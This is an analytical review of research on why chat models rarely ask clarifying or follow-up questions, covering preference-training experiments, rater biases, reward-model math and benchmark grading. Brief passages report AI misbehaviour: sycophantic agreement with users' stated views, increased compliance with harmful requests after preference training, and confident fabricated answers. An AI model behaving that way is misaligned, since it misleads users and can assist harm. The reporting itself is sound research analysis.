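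People agreed with each other more than the model agreed with them, but professionals still differed a good deal about when to ask, so a model that asks at a different point may still have chosen a sensible one. Researchers can judge placement more firmly when they build the ambiguity into the task. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous expression refers to. An instruction-tuned model asked on 51.9% of the episodes that needed no question and asked nothing on 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. This model asks often, so measuring frequency alone would miss how poorly its questions are placed.

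Shaikh and colleagues also read 160 cases in which the human used a grounding act and the model didn't, and sorted 132 of them into categories. In 44% of these the model left out an empathetic acknowledgment, in 39% a follow-up question, and in about 17% a clarification. Much of the measured gap therefore concerns empathy rather than questions.

### Ten checkpoints of Mistral 7B

Comparing OpenAI's models gave a first hint about the cause. On ESConv, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI trained with an older procedure asked follow-ups in 29.35% of messages, about as often as the human supporters. The ChatGPT version asked them in 10.76% and GPT-4 in 12.26%. But OpenAI doesn't publish its training procedures, so the difference could come from anything that changed between the models.

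Shaikh and colleagues therefore trained a model themselves, starting from the open model Mistral 7B and largely following the published recipe for a chat model called Zephyr. For the SFT stage, they made three passes through UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations, and saved ten evenly spaced copies of the model, called checkpoints. They then took the checkpoint with the highest kappa and trained it with DPO for three passes through UltraFeedback, again saving ten checkpoints. They ran the ESConv simulation on every checkpoint.

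During SFT, kappa showed no relation to the amount of training. During DPO, kappa fell with more training steps, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.89 for acknowledgments and −0.78 for clarifications, each significant at the 5% level. This is the paper's strongest evidence for the causal claim, because everything except the DPO training stayed the same.

Those correlations show that agreement fell fairly steadily, but not by how much. The correlation would be −1 even if kappa dropped by only a thousandth at every checkpoint. The ten checkpoints also come from one run, each trained from the one before, so they aren't independent observations and the statistical significance is overstated. DPO also started from the best SFT checkpoint. The best of ten noisy scores is usually best partly by luck, so the later models would probably have looked somewhat worse even if DPO had done nothing.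 A second run from an average checkpoint would have helped.

The flat line during SFT may miss an early change, because the first checkpoint came after a tenth of the training and the paper has no results for Mistral before SFT. Such a change is plausible, because a model first learns to converse during SFT. In *The Oracle Has Spoken*, Chen, Babkin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia, a family of open pretrained models, on three sets of conversations. GPT-4's average rating of the largest model's turn-taking rose from 1.82 to 7.25, and its average rating of how well that model recognised the user's intention rose from 1.75 to 7.56. Chen and colleagues didn't count grounding acts or test preference training.

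The base rates before and after DPO look different from the correlations:

| Act | Human rate (%) | Rate after SFT (%) | Rate after DPO (%) | Kappa after SFT | Kappa after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.87 | 20.03 | 15.99 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Acknowledgment | 12.89 | 12.08 | 19.11 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Clarification question | 3.05 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

With preference training, Mistral's follow-ups became rarer, but its acknowledgments rose by more than half and its clarifications doubled. Each message has at most one label, so the rates can be added, and the share of messages with any grounding act rose from 32.6% to 36.0%. The abstract's claim that preference training "leads to a reduction in generated grounding acts" is therefore true of Mistral's follow-ups but not of its total. Kappa fell for all three acts, though each change was smaller than the paper's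 95% margins of error, which range from 0.08 to 0.16.

Working back from these numbers shows that kappa fell for one reason with follow-ups and another with acknowledgments. About 45% of Mistral's follow-ups came where the human supporter also asked one, both before and after DPO, but the model asked fewer of them after DPO. It used slightly more acknowledgments in the same places as the human, but added many others elsewhere, so the share that matched the human's fell from about 37% to 27%. The word "erodes" covers both changes, although too few questions and too many acknowledgments would annoy people in different ways.

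The ESConv sample contains few clarifications. Its 100 conversations of 22 messages, half of them by the expert, make at most 1,100 expert messages, and the human experts asked for clarification in about 34. Mistral did so in about five before DPO and about ten after. The two kappa values, 0.12 and 0.10, each correspond to only two or three places where Mistral and the human both asked. GPT-4's labelling errors could easily produce or hide changes of that size. The human teachers asked for clarification in 3.77% of some 4,600 messages, or about 170 times, so running the checkpoints on the teaching conversations would have given a much better test of clarification, the act that matters most for the claim.

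### Llama 7B and human preferences

GPT-4 supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback, so Mistral may have learned GPT-4's dislikes rather than people's. Shaikh and colleagues therefore also tested models from Archangel, a public suite built for studying instruction tuning and preference training. They used versions of Llama 7B trained with either DPO or PPO on human feedback from three sources, including HH-RLHF. According to *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), people produced that dataset by choosing between replies in multi-round conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. The table gives the rate of each act as a percentage, with kappa in brackets.

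| Act | Human | Pretrained | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.87 | 15.59 (0.18) | 15.21 (0.19) | 11.21 (0.12) | 12.12 (0.13) |
| Acknowledgment | 12.89 | 15.28 (0.23) | 16.73 (0.29) | 16.11 (0.18) | 14.05 (0.20) |
| Clarification question | 3.05 | 3.01 (0.14) | 2.24 (0.14) | 2.11 (0.05) | 2.58 (0.07) |

Kappa fell for every act under both methods. The paper reports average falls of 42.5% after DPO and 39.0% after PPO. Both are larger relative falls than Mistral's, and the models had learned from people. After DPO, Llama produced almost as many acknowledgments as before, but the share that came where the human had also acknowledged dropped from about 35% to 27%.

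Shaikh and colleagues also report that the base rate of grounding acts fell by an average of 12.1% after DPO and 7.0% after PPO. The PPO average combines a 20% fall in follow-ups and a 16% fall in acknowledgments with a 15% rise in clarifications, from 2.24% to 2.58%. That rise amounts to about four messages, and DPO's reduction in clarifications, from 2.24% to 2.11%, amounts to one or two, so neither is evidence that the algorithm changes how often models clarify. The steep fall in kappa for clarifications probably also reflects only a few messages, with the model matching the human about five times after SFT and two or three times after preference training. The paper gives no margins of error for these models.

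The decline in follow-ups is the best-supported result. They fell by 4.0 percentage points in Mistral after DPO, by 4.0 in Llama after DPO and by 3.1 in Llama after PPO, so the decline appears across two base models, two algorithms, and both human and AI raters. Human supporters asked follow-ups in 27.87% of messages and Llama in 11.21% after DPO, a gap of nearly 17 points. The effect of preference training is modest by comparison, since over 12 of those points were already there in the pretrained model, which had seen no preferences. Similarly, SFT removed more clarifications than DPO did.

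Later papers sometimes cite the result in stronger terms. *STaR-GATE* (2024), which trains models to ask clarifying questions, describes RLHF as correlating negatively with a model's attempts to ask follow-up questions or to acknowledge. Shaikh and colleagues report correlations for DPO, and these concern agreement with where humans place such acts, while Mistral's attempts to acknowledge went up.

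### Do the preference data penalise questions?

If preference training reduces questions, the preference data should favor replies with fewer of them. Shaikh and colleagues counted questions in UltraFeedback and found fewer in preferred replies than in rejected ones, a gap far too large to be chance with this much data. Questions are also uncommon in the SFT data, UltraChat, where the assistant asks one in only 11.83% of samples.

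The count is crude because it includes rhetorical questions and offers of further help as well as clarifications. How the dataset was made also matters. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) describes UltraFeedback as 64,000 instructions from various sources, with 256,000 replies written by models such as LLaMA and scored by GPT-4. If weaker models answered worse and asked more questions, questions would be less common among the winning replies even if GPT-4 did not penalize them. The instructions also include prompts from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, and FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks. Many of these prompts are complete as they stand, so GPT-4 may have been right to mark down a reply that asked a question.

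The two replies in a human preference pair can also differ in kind. *Amulet* (2025), which studies how to judge multi-turn conversations, labelled replies by dialogue act, meaning what a reply does, such as asking or informing. The preferred and rejected replies performed different acts in 77% of pairs in HH-RLHF, but the same act in 64% of pairs in WildFeedback, another preference dataset. Preference training on HH-RLHF therefore gives a model many chances to learn which acts to use. To support the claim that this training makes models ask less, we would also need to know whether questions tend to be preferred or rejected, which these percentages don't show.

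### Telling a model to ask

Shaikh and colleagues also tried asking for grounding directly, with a system prompt for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). They told the model to ask clarification questions to verify its understanding or resolve an ambiguity, to use follow-up questions, and to acknowledge what the person says. They also told it to do this like a trained therapist and not to overdo it.

On ESConv, the prompt raised follow-ups from 10.76% of messages to 42.32%, about one and a half times the human supporters' rate. Acknowledgments rose from 1.05% to 2.54% and clarifications from 0 to 1.16%. The model asked about thirteen clarification questions, none where the human asked one, and kappa for clarifications went from 0 to −0.02. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that the prompt made the model overeager and barely improved its agreement with people, and that the gap is "difficult to address by prompting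 alone".

The follow-up results don't fit that conclusion very well. With the prompt, GPT-3.5's kappa for follow-ups more than doubled, from 0.12 to 0.26, which is higher than any other model in the comparison and not far below the 0.36 between two professionals. Without the prompt, GPT-3.5 asked a follow-up in about 18% of the places where the human did, and with it, in about 64%. The share of its follow-ups that matched the human's fell only slightly, from about 47% to 42%. So the model asked four times as often and placed its questions nearly as well as before, although users would still have had to deal with the extra ones. Training had not removed GPT-3.5's ability to ask follow-ups at reasonable moments. The results for clarifications are worse, but they rest on thirteen questions.

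### Newer open checkpoints

Both models that went through controlled training were small and from 2023, and the preference data were from the same period. Repeating the experiment with newer models would be fairly easy, because several developers now publish a checkpoint after each training stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of post-training and language varieties, lists freely downloadable checkpoints from before and after DPO for OLMo 2 at four sizes, OLMo 3, Tülu 2, Tülu 3 and Zephyr. Nobody appears to have published a count of grounding acts across these checkpoints.

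The answer might well be different for newer preference data. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers added synthetic multi-turn conversations to the preference data and took steps to counter the tendency of such data to reward long replies. The conversations are rather different from UltraFeedback, but it is an open question whether their preferred replies ask more questions than the rejected ones.

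The closest thing to a replication is a study of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user seems to think. Shaikh and colleagues point out that sycophancy is related to a failure to check, since both take the user's message for granted. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested OLMo 3, OLMo 3.1 and Tülu 3 after pretraining, SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning. In every pipeline, post-training raised agreement with the user's stated view, but the stage responsible varied. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the sharpest rise came with DPO, where the effect of stating a view went from +19 to +42. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of adding "right?" to a question grew only after reinforcement learning. If grounding behaves the same way, no single stage will explain it in every model.

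*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared how well pretrained models and their post-trained versions predict human behaviour. The pretrained version did better in almost every pair, and among the Qwen models the loss from post-training grew with each generation. The average effects were small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations depending on the type of model. This result fits the falling kappa in Mistral and Llama, because kappa also measures how closely a model follows human choices. However, the comparison doesn't separate preference training from the rest of post-training, and predicting behaviour in other tasks is very different from knowing when to ask.

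Mistral's extra acknowledgments may also have a parallel in how closely models echo users. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) found that all sixteen models it tested stayed closer than people do to the words and meaning of the previous message, and that every instruction-tuned model also copied the message's grammar more than people do. A model that echoes the user will often seem to be acknowledging them. The study does not establish whether preference training, the other tuning data or next-word prediction causes this.

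DPO can also make models ask more. In *It Depends* (2025), researchers ran DPO on about 1,340 replies to questions with ambiguous references, plus 30 cases in which the question was plainly ambiguous and needed clarification. Afterwards the model shifted markedly towards clarifying and hedging in all five languages they tested. They recommend adding examples that encourage direct answers, because the model now held back where it should have answered. DPO also reduced Mistral's follow-ups, but here it produced more questions because the data favoured them. The effect of preference training on grounding must therefore depend heavily on which replies are marked as preferred.

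A test of that would change only the comparisons. Ai2 (2026), in an article on its open post-training tools, describes how the interpretability company Goodfire did this for a different behaviour. Preference training had made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the change to individual pairs in which the preferred reply complied and the rejected one discouraged the request, then tested whether targeted changes reduced the problem without losing the model's other gains. Researchers could do the same for questions by removing or reversing the pairs in which a reply with a clarification question lost to one without, repeating the DPO stage, and counting how often the new model asks.

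## Why would rating single replies teach a model not to ask?

Removing the preference pairs in which a clarification question lost would change a model only if raters reject such questions more often than they choose them. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that they do, because a rater has to judge a question before seeing what it leads to. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, make the same conjecture and add that raters may not know what the user wanted. Su and Cardie also hypothesise that the reward signal is why models often recognise that a question is ambiguous but answer it anyway.

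For the hypothesis to hold, raters have to prefer the direct answer in most comparisons, the reward model has to score it higher as a result, and training on that score has to make the model less likely to ask. The last two steps follow from the formulas for RLHF and DPO, so most of the doubt is about what raters prefer.

### A worked example

Suppose people send an assistant the message "Who won the football last year?" Of those who send it, 60% mean American football and 40% mean soccer. The assistant has two candidate replies. One names the winner of the Super Bowl, and the other asks which sport the user means. Raters split the same way as users. A rater who has American football in mind prefers the answer 95% of the time, because it is correct and finished. A rater who has soccer in mind gets the wrong sport from one reply and nothing yet from the other, and chooses each of them half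 the time. The answer's share of wins is

$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.57 + 0.20 = 0.77$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this share equals $\sigma(\text{gap})$, where the gap is the difference between the two rewards. The gap is therefore $\log(0.77/0.23)$, or about 1.21.

Now suppose that the model asked the question 10% of the time before preference training. In the formula for the ideal model that Rafailov and colleagues use, each reply's old probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. Dividing the formula for one reply by the formula for the other removes $Z(x)$ and leaves the odds of asking:

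$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{ask})}{\pi^*(\text{answer})} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times e^{-1.21/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$ the exponential is 0.30 and the odds are 0.033, so the model asks 3.2% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ the exponential is 0.089 and the model asks 1.0% of the time. Both rates are far below the 23% of comparisons in which raters chose the question.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains why the two figures differ so much. The KL penalty holds the new model close to the old one, so the old model's reluctance to ask multiplies the effect of the raters' preference for the answer. This happens even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Without any penalty, the ideal model would give only the majority's reply, even if the majority were just 51%. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with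 a term that rewards variety, and show that the ideal model then gives each reply as often as the reward model's preferences imply. In the football example, it would ask 23% of the time, more than twice as often as before training.

The 95% and 50% figures are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. The table shows the result when one or both change and the model still starts from a 10% asking rate.

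| Case | Answer wins (%) | Reward gap | Asks, β = 1 (%) | Asks, β = 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 77 | 1.21 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Soccer raters always choose the question | 57 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| 90% of raters, but still 60% of users, mean American football | 90.5 | 2.25 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Five raters judge each pair and only the majority label counts | 92 | 2.39 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| American-football raters choose the answer 75% of the time | 65 | 0.62 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
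| American-football raters choose the answer 75% of the time, and soccer raters always choose the question | 45 | −0.20 | 12.0 | 14.2 |

Asking increases only in the last case. The raters who had American football in mind matter most because there are more of them and they have good reason to prefer the answer, which gave them what they wanted without the delay of a question. Even if every soccer rater chose the question, the answer would still win most comparisons as long as the American football raters chose it more than about 83% of the time.

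### Three faults in the ratings

Herlihy and colleagues compare what a chatbot should maximise with what RLHF maximises. If $g$ is the user's goal, $x$ the request, $y$ one reply and $U$ the usefulness of the result to that user, the two objectives are roughly

$$\text{for users: } \mathbb{E}_{g,x}\big[\,U(g,\ \text{whole conversation})\,\big] \qquad \text{in RLHF: } \mathbb{E}_{g,x\,\sim\,\text{raters}}\big[\,U(g,x,y)\,\big]$$

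RLHF's objective differs from users' objectives in two ways. It scores single replies, although users care about the whole conversation, and it takes its goals from raters when they should come from users. A third problem arises when training combines the judgments of raters who disagree. Each problem needs a different fix.

**Raters cannot see the later turns.** The soccer rater in the example is indifferent because the benefit of the question, a correct answer one turn later, isn't on the screen. If soccer raters could see it, they would choose the question, and the model would ask 7.7% of the time instead of 3.2% (second row of the table). That is still below the original 10%, so hiding the later turns accounts for most of the fall in this example but not all of it.

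Common rating tasks don't show annotators how the conversation would continue after a reply. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two such tasks. In MultiPref, four annotators compare two replies to a conversation and say which is better, and whether it is slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators score each reply from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness. They can imagine the rest of the conversation, but this takes more effort than reading an answer. Those told to rate helpfulness must also decide for themselves whether a question counts as help.

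**Raters do not know what the user meant.** The requests in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 come mainly from real chatbot users, so annotators usually have to guess what a stranger wanted. If most of them guess alike, the ambiguity won't appear in their ratings. In the table, when 90% of raters think of American football, the asking rate falls to 1.2%, although 40% of users still want something else. Showing raters the next turn wouldn't help much here, because a rater playing the user would answer the clarification question with their own guess.

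When annotators guess differently about what a request means, the ambiguity shows up as disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* found that annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs in which nobody had a strong preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and found that in about a fifth, the request had several valid interpretations and the replies followed different ones. One request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One reply introduced itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other printed a database prompt and waited for a command. Multiplying the shares suggests that disagreements of this kind occur in roughly 8% of all MultiPref pairs and 5% of HelpSteer2 pairs. This estimate misses requests that every annotator misread in the same way.

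**Majority labels underrepresent minority readings.** Developers often collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. In the football example, if five raters judge each pair and each has a 77% chance of picking the answer, the answer wins the majority 92% of the time. The reward gap rises from 1.21 to 2.39, and most of the minority's objections drop out of the data. *Diverging Preferences* found a similar effect in real reward models. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels gave the winning reply an average 79% chance of being preferred, compared with 67% for a model trained on every individual judgment.

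Keeping every judgment doesn't fully solve the problem. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model never sees, such as the rater's interpretation of an ambiguous message. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average probability of beating the alternatives. This rule counts how many raters prefer a reply but ignores how strongly they prefer it.

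This matters for clarifying questions because a good one is nearly everyone's second choice. Suppose an immediate correct answer is worth 1 to a user, a correct answer after a clarifying question 0.9, and a wrong answer 0. In the football example, asking is worth 0.9 to everyone, while the direct answer is worth 1 to 60% of users and 0 to the rest, an average of 0.6. Asking is better on average, but raters who foresee the whole conversation and vote honestly will still prefer the direct answer 60% of the time, so the reward model gives it the higher score. If no reading had a majority, as in a 40–30–30 split, the same raters would prefer the question to any single answer. The fault therefore does the most damage when a majority of users share one reading, but not a large enough majority to justify assuming it.

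Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that fitting a model to numerical scores by least squares recovers the average value of each reply, which in this case favours the question. Scores like HelpSteer2's could in principle preserve the minority's strong objection, if raters with the minority reading recognise that the answer is useless to them and score the question for what it would lead to. In practice, the reward models that *Diverging Preferences* trained on HelpSteer2's scores were about as decisive on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs where annotators agreed. Reward models that predict a spread of scores for each reply detected disagreement better, with an AUROC of up to 0.65, while the ordinary models were slightly below chance. A developer could use such a model to find requests that people read in different ways, but at an AUROC of 0.65 it would miss many of them.

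The labels may also be less stable than a fixed 95% or 50% suggests. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often invent a preference on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment of whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Raters might be more consistent when comparing a question with an answer than when judging harm.

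### Long, complete and confident replies

A model that rarely asks questions produces few comparisons between questions and answers. If both candidate replies come from a model that asks 10% of the time, 18% of the pairs contain one question and one answer. If the model asks 2% of the time, only about 4% do. The reward model therefore learns mostly from comparisons between two answers and has to extrapolate when it scores a question. If longer, more complete and more confident answers usually win, a one-line question is likely to score badly even if no rater rejected one.

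Earlier work gave reasons to expect this. Herlihy and colleagues, citing a 2023 paper by Singhal and colleagues, note that annotators may prefer longer, more detailed replies than end users do. Zhang, Knox and Choi cite *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Zhou and colleagues, as evidence that RLHF on single replies encourages overconfidence. Both cited papers are about older models, and newer work has examined the length preference more closely.

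Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people wrote their own messages to chatbots. Up to four models answered each opening message, and its writer scored every answer from 1 to 100. The raters knew what they had meant, which largely removes the problem of hidden intent, but they scored the opening replies without seeing how the conversation would have continued after each one. The researchers compared replies to the same message and controlled for differences between models, the order in which the replies appeared, and eleven other features of the text.

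A reply one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher, the largest effect of any feature measured. Relevance to the message added 3.69 points, and lists and headings added 1.93. Refusals and disclaimers such as "as an AI" lowered the score by 2.14 points. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference (0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.16), which is hard to reconcile with a general penalty for expressing uncertainty. Even the length effect is modest compared with the typical 52-point gap between the best and worst replies to a message.

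People may have good reasons to like longer replies. A rule-based search of the written feedback found that 24% of participants had asked at least once for a longer or more detailed reply and 7% for a shorter one. The search missed most such requests, so both figures are probably too low. Participants also saw longer replies as more factual and informative. The median reply was only 57 words long, which may have been too short for many messages. The study didn't count clarification questions, so it can't show whether people scored them below answers of the same length.

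*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human preference dataset, the chosen reply also has a small but consistent tendency to be longer, while refusals and politeness do little to separate chosen replies from rejected ones. People also differ in the length they prefer. *Diverging Preferences* found that disagreement over verbosity played a part in 38% of the pairs it sampled from MultiPref that divided annotators, and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, more than any other cause.

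Nobody has settled how much of this comes from careless reading. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that some voters may not read both replies carefully and may rely on length, tone or formatting. This is plausible, but it isn't based on measurements of those voters. Readers who prefer longer replies because they skim would mark down a short question however useful it was, whereas readers who want more detail might accept a question if they expected it to lead to a more detailed answer.

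Developers now test reward models for such habits directly. *BiasReducer* (2026) evaluates them on a benchmark that covers seven superficial qualities: length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. It also tests them on real votes in which people preferred the shorter reply, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and at least as heavily formatted. None of the seven categories is a preference for answering over asking, so a reward model could pass all of these tests and still mark down every clarification question.

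### Scoring questions against answers

*Diverging Preferences* includes one of the more direct tests, which used underspecified prompts from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply fulfil. GPT-4o separated the replies that asked for clarification from those that gave several possible answers. A language model judge then scored each reply on its own from 1 to 10. Replies with several answers averaged 8.48, and those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94.

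The judge compared clarifying questions with replies that covered several readings, whereas the choice in the football example is between a question and a guess at one reading. Covering several readings is a reasonable way to handle ambiguity, and it might be the best reply to "Who won the football last year?", since both winners fit into one sentence. The two groups of replies could also differ in other respects, such as length. So the 1.5-point gap shows that the judge favours one sensible strategy over another, but not whether it would also favour a confident guess.

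A second test comes closer to that choice. WildBench is a benchmark in which a language model judges replies to real user messages. The researchers took the 50 messages whose replies their reward model scored as most divisive and found that 8 were underspecified. In 6 of these, one model asked for clarification while another answered, and the reply with the question lost 5 times. The hypothesis predicts this result, but the evidence is only six cases, drawn from messages selected as likely to divide opinion.

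Both tests used a language model as the judge. This is less of a limitation for models trained on AI feedback, because a similar judge supplies their preferences, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback. For models trained on human feedback, the same experiment would need human raters. Ideally, some raters would see the user's hidden intent and others would see the next turn, to separate the effects of the two faults.

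Reward models also have trouble telling a useful question from a useless one. Zhang, Knox and Choi trained three small models to ask clarification questions about ambiguous factual queries and had each model write six candidate questions per query. They ranked the candidates with an existing reward model, Starling-RM-7B-alpha, which was trained on more than 3.8 million preferences between single replies. Training on these rankings raised the accuracy of the eventual answers, measured by F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, by 2.4 points for Llama 2 and 0.7 for Gemma, and lowered it by 0.6 for Llama 3. Ranking the same questions by the answers they led to raised accuracy by at least five points for every model. The reward model's rankings, based on the text of the questions, therefore reflected little about what asking them would achieve. The experiment didn't compare questions with direct answers,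 so it can't show a bias against asking, but it suggests that even a developer who wanted to reward questions would get poor guidance from such a model.

The question count in UltraFeedback gives a rough idea of how large the bias is in practice. Judging by that count, when only one of two replies contained a question, that reply won at most 43% of the time, compared with 23% in the football example. At 43% the reward gap is about 0.28, and with $\beta = 1$ a 10% asking rate would fall to 7.7%. That loss of just under a quarter is close to the drop of a fifth to a quarter in follow-up questions that Shaikh and colleagues measured in Mistral and Llama. The match may be accidental, since the count covers every kind of question, Llama learned from other data, and real training doesn't reach the ideal solution. A smaller $\beta$ would also make the predicted fall steeper. The preference against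 questions could still be much stronger on the ambiguous requests where a question would have helped, since the 43% is averaged over all requests.

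## What else could explain why models do not ask?

Raters who mark down questions can't fully explain why assistants seldom ask them. Before any preference training, the pretrained Llama model that Shaikh and colleagues tested asked follow-up questions only a little over half as often as human supporters. That low rate could come from the text that models learn to imitate. Tests that reward guessing could further discourage asking, as could developers who want assistants to do the task without asking first, or users who would rather correct a draft than answer a question. Some models may also fail to detect that a request is ambiguous. These explanations are compatible, and a developer's wishes can influence a model through the preference data itself.

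### Learning from text that seldom asks

Models may ask few questions because they see few during supervised fine-tuning. Only 11.83% of UltraChat samples contain a question from the assistant, and since a sample can hold several replies, the share of replies with a question is probably lower. Pretraining text may have a similar effect, because someone writing an article or a manual can't ask what the reader wants to know.

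Imitation can also teach a model to ask. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on dialogues in which the assistant asked well-chosen questions. The model went from almost never asking about vague requests to asking about most of them, without any preference training.

But instruction data can't explain why follow-ups fell again when DPO or PPO came after supervised fine-tuning. In Llama, supervised fine-tuning had hardly changed the rate of follow-ups, so the instruction data seems to have failed to correct the shortage rather than caused it.

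The pretrained model's rate of asking is uncertain. In the simulation, the model continued a real conversation in which the human supporter had often already asked questions. A model trained to predict text tends to repeat such a pattern, so it might ask less when given only one vague message from a stranger. The instruction to play a therapist may also have had less effect on a model without instruction training. VagueBench would be a better test, but Zhang and colleagues ran it only on finished assistants.

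### When a guess scores better than a question

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models make up facts partly because developers grade them in ways that reward guessing. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" or a request for clarification scores the same as a wrong answer.

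A guess with probability $p$ of being correct earns $p$ points on average and a question earns 0, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. In the football example, naming the Super Bowl winner earns 0.6 points on average. Even answering for a reading that only 1% of users had in mind would earn more than asking which sport they meant.

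As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should state a confidence target $t$. A correct answer would still earn 1 and an abstention 0, but a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points. The average score of a guess becomes

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point and the football guess still earns 0.2. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, the guess averages −0.6, and asking is better. However, the question still earns nothing. This rule would make a model less willing to guess, but it wouldn't teach it to prefer a useful question to "I don't know".

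Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks. Nine, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, scores replies from 1 to 10, and under its instructions an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair reply containing made-up facts.

A benchmark could change models indirectly, through developers who release whichever version scores highest. The same scoring rule would act more directly in reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where a program sets the reward by comparing the model's final answer with a known solution. Kalai and colleagues don't train a model to test either possibility.

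Kalai and colleagues' theory also leaves out the kind of ambiguity that clarification questions resolve, because it defines errors by the prompt and the reply alone. In one of their examples, a user who has landlines in mind asks about phones and gets an answer about cellphones. They leave such cases for later work. Benchmark questions are also mostly complete, so a model that answered one with a question would deserve a score of zero. To explain the results on VagueBench, the habit of answering would have to carry over from complete questions to vague ones. That is plausible, but a habit learned from preference data in which most requests are clear could carry over in the same way.

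The two explanations also overlap. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes confident errors both to right-or-wrong grading and to reward models that inherit annotators' preference for confident answers. But Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce some false statements, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, so preference training evidently doesn't favour every kind of confident answer.

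### Do reasoning models ask less?

Reasoning models work through many intermediate steps before they reply, and developers usually train them with rewards for checkable answers. If these rewards taught models to guess, reasoning models should ask the fewest questions, but the evidence that they do is mixed.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini ambiguous factual questions at five levels of reasoning effort. The model could answer or ask a simulated user what they meant. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers did not consistently improve. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to decide whether to ask. But every setting used the same trained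 model, so the experiment shows the effect of longer reasoning, not of reinforcement learning.

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found the opposite tendency in the number of questions models asked in the same set of conversations. Llama 2 13B asked 276 questions, and 303 or 327 with prompts to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1 8B, a reasoning model, asked 354. But Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta did not train as a reasoning model, asked the most, at 383, so model size may matter more. The counts include irrelevant questions.

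Other comparisons suggest that reasoning makes little difference. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scored models on how far their clarification behaviour fell short of the best possible. GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, ranked second to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B, an instruction-tuned model, asked about fewer than 3% of vague queries, much like the reasoning model Qwen3.5-27B, so training for reasoning can't explain why Gemma rarely asks.

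Rewards for checkable results don't have to discourage questions either. *SpeakRL* (2025) used such rewards to train a model on tasks where the request left out information the model needed. It reports that clarification questions were vague and around 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) long early in training, then grew steadily longer and more specific. This doesn't show that the model asked more often, but it did learn to ask better questions under the type of reward that supposedly favours guessing, presumably because good questions helped it complete the tasks.

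### Noticing the ambiguity

A model that can't tell which requests are ambiguous won't ask at the right time, whatever its training rewards. Su and Cardie's models, for instance, recognised most ambiguous questions but also called many clear ones ambiguous.

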